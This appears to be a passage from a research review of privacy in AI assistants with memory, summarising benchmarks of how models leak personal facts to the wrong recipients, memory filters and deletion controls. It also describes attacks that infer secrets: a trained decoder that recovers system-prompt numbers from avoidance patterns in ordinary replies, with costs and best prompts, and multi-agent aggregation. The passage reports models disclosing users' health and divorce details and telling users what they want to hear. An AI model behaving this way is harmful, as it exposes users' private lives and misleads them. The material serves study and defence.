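The rule blocks some information that people could properly share. Suppose the owner tells Alice and Bob in separate private chats that the office will close on Friday. One item has the audience {owner, Alice} and the other has {owner, Bob}. When all three meet in a group, the agent can't use either item, even though everyone already knows about the closure.

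Software could detect that the two items mean the same thing and combine their audiences. Liu rejects this because a mistake would create a new leak. If the owner told Alice that the office would close for repairs and told Bob that it would close because of layoffs, the software could mistake these for one fact and reveal both reasons to both people.

A new member causes a similar problem. If Carol joins the group, the agent can no longer use its memories of the group's earlier discussions there, because she was not in the audience for them. This is sensible if the group discussed Carol's job application, but a nuisance if it added her to help with a conference it had spent a month planning.

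The restriction on the owner's private information may be the most inconvenient for a personal assistant. If the owner privately tells the agent that she is free on Tuesday afternoon, the agent can't use that information when Alice asks for a meeting, because Alice was not in the original audience. The owner would have to repeat the information in Alice's chat or make it public. Contextual integrity would allow the agent to tell Alice, since a calendar assistant normally shares free times with people who want a meeting.

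The rule can also allow too much, because someone who was present when an item was recorded may no longer have permission to see it. For example, someone who worked in personnel last year may have been in the chat when the agent recorded the salaries. After moving to sales, that person would still be in the item's audience. Lin and colleagues instead base access on who has permission at the time of the request, which would handle the transfer correctly if someone updated the permissions. An operator could require both tests, but the agent would then withhold even more.

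Liu did not measure how much useful information the rule withholds. The agent retrieved the permitted information in all 79 scenarios, but that figure excludes facts the rule prohibited even though people could properly have shared them. Lin and colleagues cite another evaluation, HEAMS, in which a policy on what an agent could recall reduced leaks but also made the agent share less of what it was allowed to share. Testers judging the audience rule in an office would need to count both the salaries it kept private and the ordinary questions it stopped the agent from answering.

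## Personal facts that assistants recall in the wrong setting

An assistant with only one user can still disclose that user's information inappropriately when it writes to other people on the user's behalf. Suppose Dana's personal assistant has stored her salary (60,000), a credit card debt of 4,000, the name of her blood pressure medicine and the date of her divorce hearing. If she asks it to apply for a bank loan, the loan officer needs her salary and debt but should not get the medicine or the hearing date. Liu's audience rule would withhold all four facts, since the loan officer wasn't present when Dana mentioned them. The assistant instead has to judge which facts suit the recipient and the task.

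### How a note reaches a later conversation

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves details that a user asks it to remember, and sometimes others that seem useful. It can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The older version keeps a list of separate notes, while the newer one continually updates a summary.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can write notes after each turn and Claude can do so at the end of a session. Extracted system prompts suggest that such assistants usually put the same notes at the start of every new conversation. The assistant therefore can't miss a useful note because a search failed, but a note about a user's divorce is in the context even when they ask for a recipe.

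Other systems search the notes first. They typically convert the question and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the notes closest to the question. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a reply. Searching reduces what the model reads, but it mostly selects notes by topic, so a search for notes relevant to a loan could return everything about Dana's finances, including details the bank doesn't need.

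### One profile and many recipients

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models choose which personal facts to share. They invented ten adults and had a language model generate facts about three events in each person's life, such as a divorce or a promotion. The facts covered nine domains, including health, finance and housing. Each profile had about 147 facts and 46 tasks, and each task had a recipient, such as a landlord negotiating a lease.

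GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this ten times in each of three roles taken from older privacy surveys: someone who distrusts organisations that ask for personal information, someone who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and someone who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. On average, a task had 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones, which left about 56 unscored.

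The tested model received all the facts and wrote a message to the recipient. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts that the message stated in full. It ignored partial mentions and hints, so the scores understate how much the messages conveyed. The benchmark has two measures:

- **Violation** is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once to a recipient who should not have received them. It covers every fact that is inappropriate for at least one task.
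- **Completeness** is the share of necessary facts that the model included in its message, averaged over the tasks.

In an invented example with Dana's four facts, the assistant writes to a loan officer and to her doctor, and does each task twice.

| Fact | Message to the loan officer | Message to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Necessary; included both times | Inappropriate; included the second time |
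| Card debt | Necessary; included the first time | Inappropriate; never included |
| Blood pressure medicine | Inappropriate; never included | Necessary; included both times |
| Date of divorce hearing | Inappropriate; included the first time | Inappropriate; never included |

The loan officer should have received two facts in each of two messages, but one message left out a fact, so completeness for that task is 75%. It is 100% for the doctor, so the average is 87.5%. Each of the four facts is inappropriate for at least one recipient, and two of them leaked, so the violation rate is 50%. After the first run it was 25%, because the salary had not yet reached the doctor.

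The next table gives the results for eight models after five runs of every task, as percentages.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69 | 58 |

The highest rate, Qwen's 69%, is the share of facts that reached an unsuitable recipient at least once in roughly 230 messages per profile, not the share of messages that contained a leak. Even a fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message would have a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 100 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

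Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that models with fewer violations usually complete less of the task. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but GPT-5 had the second-lowest violation rate and the third-highest completeness. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the labels were based on its own judgments of what a task requires.

#### More tasks, more runs and more notes

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running the same tasks five times raised it to 25.1%. The rate cannot fall with use, because a fact that leaks once stays in the count. It would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had leaked the same facts in every run, and reached about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵) if each run had leaked an independent random selection. The actual rate is between the two, which suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly and others by chance. A developer who tried each prompt only once would miss many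 of these leaks.

Violations also increased as the memory grew. In a test with five profiles, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and added inappropriate ones. GPT-5 revealed more and more of what it should have withheld, while its completeness stayed level. Each trial message was a single reply from a model without tools, so the results don't show what happens when an agent can also look up more facts.

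#### The right subject but too much detail

Models often chose the right domain but couldn't tell which details in it the recipient needed. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had the same weakness. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, it almost never revealed facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it revealed private details attached to relevant facts in 35.7% of cases. In Dana's loan application, such a model would probably leave out her medicine, but it might explain that the card debt came from legal fees for the divorce.

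The 2025 models sometimes shared unrelated facts too. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen, a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus, and a loan application described the applicant's weight loss. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to be helpful may lead it to share stored details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Telling the model to be more private

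Mireshghallah and colleagues also gave GPT-5 stricter instructions. One told it to include only necessary information, and another told it to put privacy first and leave out any fact the task could possibly do without. Whenever violations fell, completeness fell too, apparently because the model wrote less. An instruction like this might keep Dana's divorce out of her loan application but also leave out the debt the bank needs to know about.

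In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), newer models followed a similar instruction with much smaller drawbacks. Each model answered a routine message, such as a request for hotel preferences, on behalf of an invented person. The memory held 27 ordinary statements and three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The privacy tests used only tasks that didn't require information from those three records.

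The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies named the attribute, and the percentage of replies that met all the task's requirements. In each pair, the first figure is for an ordinary prompt and the second is for one with an added instruction to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named the attribute | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|
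| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 → 0.0 | 95.1 → 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 → 0.9 | 90.9 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 → 0.0 | 92.0 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 → 2.9 | 97.5 → 96.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 → 14.7 | 97.1 → 94.8 |

The models may have improved since GPT-5, but they also had an easier task. They had one attribute to leave out, compared with about 84 facts in *CIMemories*, and they could meet a requirement without giving the reason for it, for example by choosing a vegetarian meal. The first column also counts only replies that named the attribute, not those that let a reader infer it from hints.

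More reasoning also helped when the prompt did not mention privacy. GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.9% at high effort, and it met the task's requirements about equally often at both levels. *CIMemories* had a similar result for Qwen 3 30B, whose reasoning version had fewer violations with almost no loss of completeness.

### Facts that turn up in unrelated answers

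A remembered fact can be out of place even if nobody else sees it. Suppose Dana asks why she keeps getting headaches, and the assistant's answer dwells on an exam she failed at university. The answer may be less useful or may upset her, even though she already knows about the exam. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. It would become a disclosure to a third party only if someone else read the answer, for instance because Dana forwarded it to her sister.

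Their benchmark has 200 cases of this kind. Software searched for combinations of notes and questions that made several models fail, and the team tested the best candidates on other models. They then added notes unrelated to the question, for an average of ten per case, and checked every case by hand. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each tested model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer failed.

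Across 18 models, the failure rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B, with a median of 53%. Facts about education leaked most often into questions about health, in 61% of those cases. When the researchers randomly swapped the notes between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures depended mostly on how particular notes fitted particular questions. Because the researchers had searched for such combinations, the median is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

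Another 200 cases tested whether a stored belief would sway an answer that should be objective. The median failure rate was about 98%, so a model that keeps unrelated facts out of its answers can still tell users what they want to hear.

The benchmark also includes 100 cases in which a good answer depends on the notes, so a model can't do well by ignoring its memory. GPT-4o leaked facts in 13% of the cross-domain cases, but it failed to make full use of the notes in 53% of the cases that depended on them. It also had the lowest violation rate and the lowest completeness in *CIMemories*, which suggests that it protected privacy partly by using less of its memory. A model can do fairly well on both measures, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. It leaked facts in 18% of the cross-domain cases and failed to make full use of the notes in 2% of the cases that depended on them.

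### Choosing and arranging the notes

Software can reduce leaks by changing which notes the model reads or how the prompt arranges them. Pulipaka and colleagues, Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, and Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested several methods on cases from *PersistBench*:

- **Similarity threshold.** The prompt includes only notes that are similar enough to the question.
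- **Selection by a model.** A separate language model reads the notes and picks the ones to include.
- **Selection by parts.** A model splits each note into parts and describes them, for example as a current preference or an unverified claim. Fixed rules then decide which parts to include.
- **Grouping by domain.** The prompt still includes every note, but under headings such as health and finance. One version uses 11 fixed headings and another lets the model add its own.

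The table gives average percentages before and after each change. The last column shows how often an answer failed to properly use a helpful note.

| Method | Tested by | Cross-domain leakage | Useful notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50 → 0 | 20 → 97 |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → 24.4 | 23.3 → 71.3 |
| Selection by a model | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50 → 31 | 19 → 27 |
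| Selection by parts | Liu and Ding | 38.6 → 27.8 | 4.1 → 5.2 |
| Grouping, fixed headings | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → 50.5 | 23.3 → 24.4 |
| Grouping, flexible headings | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → 47.4 | 23.3 → 20.7 |

The studies used different models, so the changes are easier to compare than the final rates. A strict similarity threshold is hardly worth using, because it removes nearly all the benefit of memory along with the leaks. A note can be relevant to an answer without resembling the question. For example, if Dana asked for a cold remedy, her blood pressure medicine might matter a great deal, though her question would not mention blood pressure.

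Flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models that Hannoon and colleagues tested, with no loss of useful recall on average. The method requires few resources, but it leaves every note in the prompt and fails when a note belongs to more than one domain. The evidence is also mixed, since Liu and Ding found no significant benefit from headings alone in a test on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The effect of selection by parts varied widely between models. Leakage fell from 44.0% to 14.5% in Qwen 3.7 Max and from 37.0% to 22.5% in Kimi K2.6. In GPT-OSS 120B it rose from 64.0% to 70.0%, which could be due to chance. On another benchmark with four kinds of task, the method reduced the overall failure rate from 46.2% to 37.4%. But the model also ignored appropriate preferences more often, in 20.0% of relevant cases, up from 14.7%. That increase exceeded the limit Liu and Ding had set before the test.

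Removing a note seems to work better than warning the model about it. In another experiment, the model received all the notes with labels describing how much influence each should have, and it failed in 42.5% of cases. When the software also removed the notes with the lowest influence scores, the failure rate fell to 25.0%.

#### Filtering messages to other people

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested a filter for cases where a leak would reach someone else. Their assistant, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning, searched its memory before writing a message. Another model checked each note the search found and passed sensitive information to the assistant only if the task clearly needed it.

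The filter reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 57.6% to 31.8%. The share of helpful messages fell from 74.9% to 70.1%, while the share that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%. The loss in helpfulness is a reasonable trade-off for fewer leaks, though almost a third of the tasks still had one.

The loss in helpfulness is much larger when the filtered memory is compared with a simpler design that put the stored notes straight into the prompt. That design produced helpful messages in 94.7% of tasks, about 25 percentage points more than the filtered memory, but it leaked in 69.0% of them. With no memory, leaks fell to 2.9% and helpful messages to 33.9%. The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences between systems may not be reliable.

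### Limiting or deleting what is stored

If a user never wants an assistant to use a fact, it is safer not to store it. Goel and colleagues tested rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" on MilaMem, a memory system they built. A language model checked each incoming fact and discarded those that the user's rule prohibited. Afterwards, the system could recall at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts, but it had also lost 15.5% of the permitted ones. A rule against storing health information might therefore also remove some of the user's travel plans.

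Deleting a fact later was less reliable. In 100 conversations, a user mentioned several related facts and then asked the assistant to forget one. A deletion counted as successful only if the assistant could recall the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterward. MilaMem succeeded in 47% of cases and Letta, another memory system, in 19%. Three other systems never succeeded, partly because of how the researchers connected them. Mem0, for example, can delete records by their identifiers, but the test didn't give the assistant access to that function.

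Requests to correct a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. The test was demanding because the assistant also had to update other facts that depended on the changed one. If Dana moved house, the assistant would have to stop using her old commute as well as her old address.

Even a successful deletion can leave a copy. MilaMem hides a deleted note from searches but keeps it in a raw log. It reports which notes it has hidden but doesn't check whether the same information appears elsewhere.

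### Memory controls in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers and correct it. OpenAI says the summary may omit details, so Dana can't use it to confirm that a fact is gone. A list of sources may also appear below a reply that used personal context, with links to the chats, files or emails it came from. The list could help her find where an unwanted fact came from, but it may not show everything that influenced the reply.

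Two of the controls do less than their names might suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the original source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" erases the remembered information shown in the summary but keeps past chats. If Dana later turned memory back on, ChatGPT could learn about the divorce again from those chats.

To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, along with any copies in other chats, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use limited information from a user's earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations, which is what OpenAI's safety summaries are for.

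A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't create memories, but it can now use existing ones. When OpenAI introduced memory, it promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory". Zahn (2026) reports in *ChatGPT*, a Notebookcheck news item, that this changed in late August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before their first message and can't switch afterwards. Someone who expects the original behaviour could start a temporary chat to keep her history out of an answer and still get a personalised reply. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days.

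Some users can also limit ChatGPT's memory to a project, a group of related chats. Chats inside the project can't refer to chats outside it, or vice versa. This is a firmer boundary than headings in a prompt, because it controls which conversations ChatGPT can draw on. If Dana discussed her divorce only in its own project, ChatGPT could not use those chats when it wrote a loan application elsewhere. But a project doesn't distinguish between recipients. If she used it to write to both her lawyer and her landlord, the model would still have to judge whether to mention the hearing to the landlord.

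## Secrets inferred from answers that never state them

An assistant can leave every sensitive note out of a message and still reveal a secret, because someone may be able to infer it from several facts that are harmless on their own, or from small regularities in what the model writes while protecting it.

### Facts from separate sessions

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. In each case, a user's sessions together reveal something private that no single session does. The following example is simplified from one in the paper, with Dana as the user.

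| Session | What the assistant stores | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's next appointment is on 14 May | A date |
| 2 | She booked the appointment with code R7 | A code |
| 3 | A public directory lists R7 as grief counselling at Elm Street Clinic | What the code means |

Dana later asks the assistant to write to her manager requesting the morning of 14 May off. The manager needs only the date. If the assistant writes that Dana has grief counselling at Elm Street Clinic on 14 May, it discloses something she never explicitly told it. Checking each record as it arrived would not have prevented this, because the assistant could not interpret the code until it received the directory entry.

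Each protected fact in MemJoin links a person to a service or personal attribute, a place and a date. To check the cases, the researchers had three language models read the sessions. None could find the link between the person and the service in any single session, and at least two had to recover the whole fact from the full history. None could recover it after the researchers broke one of the connecting references.

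Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five records for an everyday task that did not require the protected fact. Qwen 3.5 9B, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task did not need, answered each task three times. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the whole fact.

The disclosure rate ranged from 5.9% with LangMem to 13.9% with A-Mem. It was 22.9% when the model read the full original sessions, and zero when it had no history. Across seven open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, the rate with retrieved memory ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. The researchers did not use large commercial models to write answers.

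These rates leave out partial disclosures. An answer such as "Dana has grief counselling that morning" would not count because it omits the clinic, even though her manager would learn what she most wanted to keep private. With the memory system MemGPT, 93 of 864 answers stated the whole fact and another 131 stated part of it, though not always in connection with the user.

A low rate can also mean that a system has lost information rather than protected it. In about 40% of trials, LangMem's stored records lacked the service, the place or the date. A-Mem and MemGPT always supplied all three, yet the model disclosed less than it did from the original sessions, perhaps because the records were less strongly connected.

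Yang and colleagues tested how much these connections matter by replacing shared names and codes in the records with labels that did not match. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date stayed readable, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A scan of the memory for sensitive words would have given the same result before and after the change.

#### Five defences

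The table shows how five defences affected two of the memory systems, as percentages of cases.

| Defence | A-Mem: disclosed | A-Mem: task completed | MemGPT: disclosed | MemGPT: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2 | 20.2 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| Masking names, places and dates | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Breaking the links between records | 5.6 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 20.6 |
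| Retrieving only one record | 0 | 13.2 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Checking the finished answer | 0 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 28.1 |

Masking and single-record retrieval stopped every disclosure because the model never had all three parts of a fact, but the model also completed fewer tasks. Breaking the links reduced task completion much less, but the model refused all or part of a request almost twice as often.

Checking the finished answer looks best by a wide margin, but the rise in completed tasks comes largely from the scoring. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each answer and could keep it, delete words from it or replace it with a refusal. In 84 of the 288 cases, an answer counted as complete only if it left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details was enough to turn some failures into successes. In the other 204, average completion across all six memory systems fell from 13.6% to 12.0%,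 which could be due to chance.

The researchers also told the checking model who would receive the answer and why, what that person was allowed to know, and which kinds of information were off limits. An ordinary filter would lack this information. For the message to Dana's manager, someone would have had to specify in advance that the manager may learn the date but not the reason.

Another option is to train the model that writes the answers. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had trained to follow contextual integrity. It disclosed the whole fact in at most 1.0% of cases, compared with 2.8% to 6.9% for the original model. Much of that improvement came from a new prompt, and the trained version also completed fewer tasks.

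How much these defences reduce the assistant's usefulness is hard to judge from MemJoin, because the model completed only about a fifth of the tasks even without them. A more capable assistant might lose less usefulness with these defences, or might be better at joining the facts.

### Conclusions that the recipient draws

MemJoin counts a leak only when the agent states the conclusion. An agent can also supply the pieces and leave the recipient to combine them, as with the two averages that revealed Dana's pay. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists this among three common ways in which agents violate privacy. It notes that a filter on finished messages has particular trouble catching such leaks, because the message may contain no sensitive data.

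Suppose an assistant invites Dana to a meeting with the IT department and the head of personnel, and asks her to bring her laptop and building pass. Dana will probably guess that she is being dismissed, even though the invitation doesn't mention it.

PrivacyFlow tries to anticipate such guesses before the agent acts. The agent traces where each piece of information came from, estimates what the recipient already knows, and simulates what the recipient could work out from the planned message. It then sends a reduced version, blocks the message or asks the user. For Dana's invitation, the agent might leave out the guest list and the request for her laptop.

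Across six models, the method raised the share of task sequences completed without a detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. A simple privacy instruction changed the share of individual steps without a violation by at most 3.2 points. These figures cover all kinds of violation, including plain disclosure to the wrong person, so they don't separately measure how well the simulation prevents secrets from being deduced.

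The pieces can also come from different agents. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several agents one table each. In one example, the first agent could match customer numbers to names, the second could match them to purchases, and the third had insurance claims. Someone who questioned all three could learn that a customer named John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition, and conclude that he was worried about his heart.

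The researchers used 119 scenarios, some with a harmful conclusion and some with a useful one. They gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so the test is close to a worst case. With two of the three models tested, agents that only reasoned step by step before replying blocked 31% to 39% of the harmful queries. When each agent also estimated what the questioner was trying to learn, they blocked 89% to 97%, but only 53% to 62% of the harmless requests succeeded. Agents that shared a record of their answers and let any one of them veto a reply achieved the best balance, blocking 86% to 90% of the harmful queries while 66% to 70% of the harmless requests succeeded.

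The salary assistant needs the first average in the shared record to recognise that a second would expose Dana's pay. If the colleague asks for the second average in a new session, the request looks like an ordinary question about a group of four people.

### A protected number in ordinary replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and elsewhere, reports a leak that no reader would notice. The researchers put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and trained a small language model to infer the secret from the replies.

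This decoder learned from examples with known answers. Anyone with access to a commercial model can create such examples by putting a secret in the system prompt, collecting the replies, and repeating with other secrets. The decoder needs only the text of the replies, not the model's internal calculations.

At its best, the decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the whole number in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1 in 10,000 by chance. For eight-digit secrets, it recovered at most 41% of individual digits, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

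The four-digit result is more impressive because the decoder had seen few of the test secrets before. There are only 100 two-digit secrets, and the decoder had trained on examples of every one in the test. The 82% depended on follow-up requests that the researchers chose based on the digits recovered so far. Without those requests, the figure for Claude was 44%.

Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly resisted the decoder. It never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits, but it identified a single-digit secret 99% of the time with Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time with GPT-5.4 nano.

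#### How avoidance marks a number

Fairoze and colleagues think the secret leaks because the model follows the instruction not to reveal it. A model told to keep a number secret tends to avoid writing it, even where it would turn up by chance, so someone can infer the number by noticing that it appears less often than expected.

In an invented example, an assistant is keeping the digit 7 secret, and someone asks it for 200 random digits. Models produce some digits more often than others, so the table also gives the counts when the same model has no secret.

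| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret | 2 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| Protecting 7 | 2 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 27 | 22 | 25 | 5 | 29 | 15 |

This model rarely writes 0 even in the first row, while 7 falls from 40 there to 5 in the second. An observer with only the second row would miss that drop and guess 0, the rarest digit. The decoder learns each model's usual outputs in much the same way, which is why it needs so many examples.

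The paper measures this avoidance as follows:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) ÷ P(uniform)

P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if every number were equally likely. In the example, 7 makes up 2.5% of the digits instead of 10%, so suppression is 1 − 0.025 ÷ 0.1 = 0.75.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95). The two resistant models hardly suppressed the number, so they seem to have resisted leaking because they followed the instruction less closely, not because they protected the number better. But the correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models, and among the leaky ones, suppression did not clearly predict how much leaked. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 but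 leaked more.

A test with several numbers in the same context gives better evidence. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models tested, but never meaningfully more often than chance from the other two. A number's presence in the context was therefore not enough for the decoder to recover it.

Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) found a similar effect with words. They gave models a secret word, told them to avoid anything associated with it and asked for a short story. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. An observer who knew this pattern could narrow the 15 stories to the four or five without a lighthouse.

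Under a milder instruction not to mention or hint at the secret word, most models instead wrote about things related to it. When the secret was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument. Short jokes leaked nothing because the models told much the same few jokes regardless of the secret.

#### More forceful instructions

If avoidance causes the leak, a stronger warning could make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with five instructions and two-digit secrets. The table shows the share of individual digits that the decoder got right. Random guessing would score 0.1.

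| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Firm warning, with the number at the end | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.712 |
| Standard warning | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
| One line asking the model to keep the number private | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| Entry in a memory file marked confidential | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

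For Claude, recovery rose from 0.054 with the one-line instruction to 0.643 with the longest. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

The low scores do not show that the secrets were safe. In the wording test, the researchers trained the decoder only on replies under the standard warning, so it may have missed a different pattern under the others. That test also used only ten secrets. In the test with several numbers, some of the secrets were also in a memory file. In those cases, the decoder recovered the whole two-digit number from Claude 23% of the time when the file held little else, and 3% of the time when the context was full of other numbers. For Gemini, it succeeded about 60% of the time in both conditions. Chance was 1%.

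In another experiment, by contrast, a firmer warning reduced leakage. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an observer could tell from one list of numbers which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Accuracy was 79.2% with a plain instruction not to reveal the PIN and 44.0% when the prompt also warned of a leakage audit. Chance was 20%. The observer had a copy of the model and could calculate how likely it was to produce each list, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier one. An operator can't assume that a firmer warning will either reduce or increase leakage.

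#### What the attack requires

The headline rates describe favourable conditions for the attacker:

- **Many queries.** For the 82% result, the researchers put the one-time cost of collecting examples from Claude at about $5,000, for 200,000 queries. The two-digit attack cost about $50 to $130. Once trained, a decoder can be used against anyone who uses the same model.
- **A known length.** A decoder trained on four-digit secrets can produce only four-digit answers.
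- **A named secret.** The prompt has to identify the value to protect. A general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid.
- **The best prompts.** The published rates come from the most successful combination of request and decoder. Requests for lists of numbers as long as the secret leaked the most, while creative writing and short chats leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

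The last condition would only partly protect an office assistant that mostly writes emails. In a further test with 178 real requests from chatbot users, the researchers hid a single digit and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. The best decoder for each model still identified the secret in 26% to 79% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. The clues varied by model and included the length and wording of the replies.

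An attacker who knows what a job usually pays has far fewer possibilities to consider for a salary than for these secrets. But a pay table has dozens of figures, and the instruction "do not disclose anyone's salary" doesn't refer to a particular one. Fairoze and colleagues did not test either difference.

They showed that an attacker who can influence an agent's instructions is a more serious threat than one who only reads its ordinary replies.

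#### Personal facts

The results were much weaker for realistic personal information. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected facts at a time from one of the invented profiles in *CIMemories*. The decoder then predicted from Claude's messages whether a particular fact had been in the context.

The paper scores this by "advantage", the share of facts correctly identified as present minus the share wrongly identified as present, so random guessing scores zero. The decoder scored 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked only for facts stated in the text.

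Given 100 facts that were in the context and 100 that were not, the decoder would correctly flag about 64 and wrongly flag about 32. The other model would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag two. If the decoder were adjusted to wrongly flag only two as well, it would correctly flag 14, which is an improvement over eight but still poor evidence about any one person.

The decoder also detects only whether a given fact was present, so the attacker must already suspect that fact to test for it. In one example, it correctly detected a memory about two adoption books that the email never mentioned, but an attacker who didn't already suspect that memory would have learned nothing.

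### Filters, refusal tests and keeping the secret out

A refusal test measures only whether a model reveals a secret when asked. All eight models in Fairoze and colleagues' experiment passed such a test, including those that leaked every two-digit number. Checking whether an agent completes its task can also miss privacy failures. When Staab and colleagues ran an OpenClaw agent through 240 steps of office and household work, they found 87 privacy failures, and in 67 of those steps the agent had completed the task.

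Output filters catch more, but they check only the explicit content of a message. The filter in MemJoin succeeded because the answers contained the private fact and the filter had information on what each recipient was allowed to learn. To stop the colleague from working out Dana's pay, a filter would also need a record of every figure he had already received, including those from earlier sessions.

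A filter that removes every reply containing a secret number can reveal the number by its absence. In 1,000 random two-digit numbers, each of the 100 possibilities should appear about ten times, so one that is always missing would stand out. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a stricter filter that discarded any list containing the PIN or a near copy of it. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly. Their attack requires a copy of the model, so it applies to open models but not to those that companies keep on their own servers.

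A model can't leak data it never reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and sensitive records out of any context that produces visible output. Staab and colleagues describe an earlier system, AirGapAgent, which limits an agent to the data its task requires before the agent talks to outsiders. Liu's audience rule for group chats also filters text before the model receives it, but by who was present rather than by task.

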